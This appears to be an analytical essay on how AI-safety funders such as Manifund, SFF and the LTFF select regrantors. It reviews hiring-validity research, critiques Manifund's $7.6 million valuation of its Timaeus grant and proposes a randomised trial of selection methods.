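In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. The last column is calculated from the newer estimates, assuming that scores and performance follow bell curves. A coin toss would pick the better of two people half the time, and even the best of these methods often picks the wrong one. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but it varies more across settings than the validity of work samples does.

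The work-sample figure comes from 54 studies of about 10,500 people, according to the more technical paper by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021). The figure for unstructured interviews comes from 32 studies of about 3,100 people.

Researchers still dispute how well each method predicts performance. A firm normally knows only how well the people it hired perform. If it hired only high scorers, their scores lie close together, and the correlation between score and performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Earlier researchers raised their estimates to compensate. Sackett and colleagues argued that they had raised them too far, because about 80 per cent of the studies tested existing employees, whom firms had mostly hired by other means. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) called Sackett's new ranking "flawed and misleading" because it corrects the figures for some methods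 but not others. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) rejected that criticism in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*. The exact order is therefore uncertain, but both the old and the new estimates put structured interviews well ahead of unstructured ones.

The evidence for references is weaker. They have moderate validity at best, according to The Conversation's *Will checking character references really help you find the best candidate*. Letters about women raise doubts and give faint praise more often than letters about men, though this bias disappears when referees fill in a structured questionnaire. A funder could use such a questionnaire to ask every referee which projects the candidate spotted early and which they misjudged.

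### Do referred candidates do better?

In 2021, EA Funds found that directly recommended applicants did better on its work tests. *The Facts About Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar result from the personnel records of nine large firms in trucking, high technology and call centres. Applicants referred by an employee scored higher on pre-hire assessments, and firms were more likely to hire them, although their schooling and measured abilities were similar to other applicants'.

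*The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals*, a later paper on the same firms, found that referred workers were about as productive as other workers on most measures, though they had fewer accidents in trucking and produced more patents in high technology. The firms had screened both groups before hiring, which would tend to make them more alike, so the referred applicants may still have been better to begin with. But the finding does show that higher scores before hiring need not lead to better work afterwards.

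Referred workers were also much less likely to quit. That would have helped the LTFF, which kept losing managers soon after training them, but it matters less to SFF, which appoints recommenders for one round at a time.

The value of a referral also depends on who makes it. *You'd Be Perfect for This* (Burks 2013) found that referrals from highly productive workers accounted for the extra profit firms made on referred staff, and that unsafe workers tended to refer other unsafe workers. A funder that relies on recommendations therefore needs to know which of its contacts are good judges of grantmakers, but it may have no better evidence about those contacts than about the candidates.

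*What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial at a European grocery chain. Some stores, chosen at random from 238 according to the 2018 draft, told employees about referrals or paid bonuses for them. The programmes cut staff turnover by 15 per cent. Most of the drop came from workers who had not been referred, who stayed longer apparently because staff liked having a say in hiring. Larger bonuses brought in more referrals but worse ones. The trial provides little evidence about grantmaking skill, but it shows that an organisation can test its way of recruiting by randomising it.

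Referrals can also reproduce an existing network. In a 2011 field experiment with 767 job applicants in Malawi, a firm asked applicants to refer others (J-PAL, *The Impact of Job Networks on Women's Recruitment in Malawi*). Men referred few women, even when the firm paid them according to how well the person they referred performed. Yet they could find qualified women when the firm explicitly asked for them (*Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*). This suggests that people's first suggestions poorly represent everyone they know. A funder that wants a biologist or someone based in India may do better by asking its contacts for one than by asking them for "good grantmakers".

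### How far grantmaking resembles an ordinary job

A grantmaker's performance is harder to measure than that of a call centre worker, whose calls can be counted within weeks. A grantmaker's best decision may take years to pay off, and one grant may matter more than all their others together. Supervisors' ratings are also less consistent in complex jobs. Sackett and colleagues cite figures showing that two supervisors' ratings of the same people correlate at about 0.60 in simple jobs and 0.48 in complex ones. Sackett (2023) cites a later estimate, based on 136 studies, of 0.46 for managers and supervisors and 0.61 for other workers. People judging grantmakers would probably agree even less, since they also disagree about which AI safety research is useful.

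Work samples predict job performance best when they resemble the job. Evaluating an application closely matches what an SFF recommender does, while the Future Fund's request for a grant idea was closer to a regrantor's work.

Hiring research is a good reason for funders to use the same tasks and questions for every candidate, but it can't be used to estimate how much better the resulting grants would be.

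### Manifund's review of its own grants

In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson picked three grants he liked and three he thought were less suited to regranting. He said he had low confidence in these opinions.

| Recipient | Amount | Regrantors | Richardson's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, a research group | $143,200 | Hubinger, Weinberg, Abramovitch, Kidd | Good: first money for a new line of research |
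| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast | $37,000 | Becker, Hubinger | Good: covered China and AI, which many funders avoided |
| A review of AI safety research | $9,000 | Nanda, Kidd | Good: fast, and drew in other donors |
| Epoch AI, for a new test of AI systems | $200,000 | Aschenbrenner | Poor fit: confidential, and Epoch already had large funders |
| AI Frontiers, a publication | $250,000 | Hendrycks | Poor fit: the regrantor's own organisation ran it |
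| SaferAI, a risk-management group | $100,000 | Gleave | Poor fit: perhaps growing too fast for its leaders |

The three poor fits received nearly three times as much money as the three good grants. In a note on the review, Chen wrote that the poor fits tended to be large grants to established organisations, each made by a single, extremely busy regrantor. He added that such grants could still be right, and that busy people are often busy because they are competent. He also acknowledged that famous regrantors help Manifund raise money, which is a reason to appoint them unrelated to how well they choose grants.

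Two of the poor fits came from people with earlier grantmaking experience. Aschenbrenner had helped run the Future Fund, and Gleave had been an LTFF manager. This is weak evidence that experience is a disadvantage, because Richardson reviewed only six grants, while regrantors had made about 185 before the 2025 cycle. He was also judging whether each grant made good use of regranting, and Chen stressed that staff were not calling any of the six bad.

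Hendrycks disputed the choice of AI Frontiers, which had launched only two weeks before. He thought an earlier grant of his was a fairer example because its results were already visible. It had paid for a set of 3,600 questions that test whether AI models have dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological weapons. A year later, Manifund included that grant among its six greatest successes. Someone's opinion of Hendrycks would therefore depend heavily on which of the two grants they looked at.

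### How Manifund values the Timaeus grant at $7.6 million

Timaeus studies how structure develops inside an AI model during training. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, a research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calculates what the stake of Timaeus's first donors would now be worth if they had been investors in a start-up.

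About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but to be cautious the staff credited Timaeus with only 20 per cent of the new grant, or $32 million. That is about 53 times the $599,700 Timaeus had raised in 2023. Multiplying the regrantors' $143,000 by 53 gives about $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million that Manifund reports as its total regranting budget to date.

The result depends heavily on the 20 per cent figure. At 10 per cent, the stake would be worth $3.8 million and would no longer cover the programme's cost. At 50 per cent, it would be worth $19.1 million.

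The staff also assumed that all of a year's donations formed one funding round, and that Timaeus sold the same share of itself each year. The calculation leaves out that early investors own a smaller part of a start-up each time it sells new shares. Timaeus raised more money in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If it had sold 20 per cent of itself each time, the 2023 investors' stake would have shrunk to about half its original size and been worth $3.9 million. On Manifund's own assumptions, the stake is worth at least the $5.2 million only if Timaeus sold less than about 12 per cent of itself a year.

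Donors cannot sell their stake as a start-up's investors can. The $160 million shows that Coefficient Giving has high hopes for Resolution, but it is for future research, most of which Resolution has yet to do.

### What Timaeus says about choosing regrantors

Even if the $7.6 million were exactly right, it would be weak evidence that Manifund had chosen good regrantors, partly because the regrantors influenced the later fundraising. Manifund said public comments by Hubinger and Kidd probably helped Timaeus raise money from SFF, and Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, thought the regrantors' public support had played a significant part. To that extent, the later money reflects how much other funders trusted these regrantors. But Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway. If he is right, the regrantors deserve credit for noticing Timaeus early, but their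 money mainly let it start several months sooner.

The staff also picked Timaeus because it had succeeded. They argued that a few successes can prove the programme's worth because "giving is hits-based", meaning that a small number of grants do most of the good. One enormous success can justify the cost of a programme, but it does not show that the funder's selection method produced it. Regrantors had backed 201 projects by mid-2026. If each project had a 1 per cent chance of such a success, regardless of who chose it, the chance of at least one would be about 87 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is illustrative, but a programme this large could easily have an enormous success even with ordinary regrantors.

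Manifund chose the examples for its 2026 appeal by asking Claude Cowork, an AI tool, to rank past grants, then using the top five and the eighth. This may have made the choice less personal, but the process still selected for successes.

Four regrantors also contributed to Timaeus, for different reasons. Hubinger gave the most, and he had mentored Hoogland at MATS, which supports Manifund's idea that mentors are well placed to find good people. But Weinberg, a founder's wife whose appointment was the most disputed in the first round, contributed too. If the success of Timaeus showed that Manifund was right to appoint Hubinger, it would also show that Manifund was right to appoint her.

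The project was not hard to recognise as a good one either. According to an early draft of Richardson's review, two respected researchers outside the programme had endorsed it. Chen recalled a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus, in which everyone thought it was obviously good and waited for someone else to fund it. If most regrantors would have approved the grant, making it is only weak evidence that a regrantor is among the best.

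### Does regranting develop people?

Manifund also says its programme makes promising people better grantmakers and helps them find jobs in AI safety. Its example is Joel Becker, who became a regrantor in 2023. By 2025 he was on the technical staff of METR and had co-written some of its most discussed research. One of his early grants paid Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, $7,200 for five weeks of work. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.

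Regranting may well have helped Becker by giving him a reason to talk to many researchers. But Manifund chose him because he already seemed promising, and he might have joined METR anyway. The staff also picked his case as an example after seeing how it turned out. And his successful research career doesn't show that he became a better grantmaker.

Manifund may be able to compare the people on its 2023 waiting list with those who received budgets by finding out how many in each group now work in AI safety. The two groups would still differ if staff had put their favourites first, but donors would learn more from this comparison than from one person's career.

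### Why track records are slow to inform

Suppose an ordinary regrantor has a 5 per cent chance of a major success with each grant, and a good one has a 10 per cent chance. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Over ten grants, an ordinary regrantor has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success and a good one has a 65 per cent chance. If a funder initially thinks a regrantor is equally likely to be good or ordinary, at least one success in ten grants should raise the chance that they are good only to about 62 per cent, and no successes should lower it to about 37 per cent.

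Evidence about a regrantor's skill improves slowly as they make more grants. If ten out of 100 grants succeeded, as expected from a good regrantor, the chance that the regrantor is good would rise to about 89 per cent. Manifund's 22 regrantors have made an average of about 15 grants each, and many of those grants were too small to start an organisation. According to Manifund's public list, only ten of the 146 grants in the 2025 cycle were for about $50,000 or more, and no regrantor made more than two of them.

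Funders must also decide on new budgets long before most successes are visible. All six grants in Manifund's appeal had begun by January 2024. Suppose a funder can recognise only one in five major successes within the first year. After ten grants, it will usually have seen no major successes, whether the regrantor is good or ordinary. If the funder initially gave the regrantor a 50 per cent chance of being good, seeing none should lower that only to about 47 per cent.

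Manifund advises donors to consider whose past grants have had the best returns. This is reasonable if donors account for luck. Among 20 ordinary regrantors with ten grants each, about eight would have at least one major success. Donors who heard only about those eight could easily conclude that all eight had exceptional taste.

### What this means for top-ups

Top-ups can still be worthwhile when the evidence is weak. In the same example, a regrantor with at least one success in ten grants has, on average, about an 8.1 per cent chance of success with the next, compared with about 6.8 per cent for a regrantor with none. Moving money from the second to the first would produce nearly a fifth more successes per grant. This modest advantage supports a modest top-up, but it is a poor reason to give one person four times as much as another or to stop trying newcomers.

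Hubinger and Abramovitch, who received Manifund's earliest top-ups, each contributed to three of the six successes in the 2026 appeal, more than any other regrantor. Manifund's staff may have recognised two unusually good grantmakers, but the top-ups also let the two make more grants, which gave them more chances of a success. The same staff who had praised them also helped select the successes. A fairer comparison would count successes per grant or per dollar.

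Since results come late, early top-ups have to depend on how a regrantor works. Staff can check whether the regrantor found the project themselves, whether another funder would have paid for it, and whether the regrantor explained what could go wrong. This review would be more reliable if the reviewers did not know who made each grant.

A reader commenting on Manifund's Timaeus post on the EA Forum suggested that projects repay their small funders when a larger funder later supports them. For example, if a small funder gave a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gave it $500,000, the project would use $50,000 of the larger grant to repay the small funder. This would help people who fund good projects quickly, and it would end the waiting that Chen described. But, like SFF's formula for Speculators, it would favour people who predict others' tastes over those who find overlooked projects.

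### A trial that would compare selection methods

A funder could learn more by planning the comparison before it appoints anyone. It would find candidates through nominations and a public form, and give everyone the same work test, structured interview and reference questionnaire. It would record the scores, reject only the clearly unsuitable candidates, and draw lots among the rest. The chosen regrantors would all start with the same budget, perhaps $50,000, and get no top-ups until the first review.

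The lottery matters because a funder that appointed only the highest scorers would never find out how the others would have done. The Future Fund made part of its selection at random in 2022, but published no results. A trial should also count people who make no grants, since a selection method has partly failed if the people chosen are excellent judges but have no time to make grants.

After a year, reviewers who did not know the regrantors' names, scores or route into the programme would grade a sample of the grants. They would judge whether each grant was a good bet when the regrantor made it and whether someone else would have funded the project. After three years, they would check what the projects had achieved. The funder could then see which of work tests, interviews and references had best predicted good grants, and whether nominated regrantors had done better than those who applied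 through the public form. If several regrantors funded the same project, the funder would give most of the credit to the one who found it, because otherwise people who copied a colleague's grants would look as good as the colleague.

Such a trial would need about 114 regrantors. Work samples have an average correlation with performance of about 0.26 before any corrections, and 114 people would give the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation that size at the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. With $50,000 each, they would direct $5.7 million in total. The Future Fund appointed roughly that many regrantors, but Manifund hoped for only 35 in 2026, even if it raised $5 million. A trial with 35 people could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.46 or more, which is higher than the average for any method in the table above. Several funders could run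 the same trial and combine their results.

SFF could run a cheaper test with records it probably already has. Its recommenders have each estimated the value of many of the same applicants since at least 2021. SFF could ask independent reviewers how those projects turned out and see whose estimates were most accurate. It could also ask new candidates to evaluate the old applications, though some would already know what had happened. This would test how well people evaluate applications, but not whether they can find projects. Many projects that received no money never took place, so SFF could not check the estimates for them, just as firms cannot see how applicants they did not hire would have performed.
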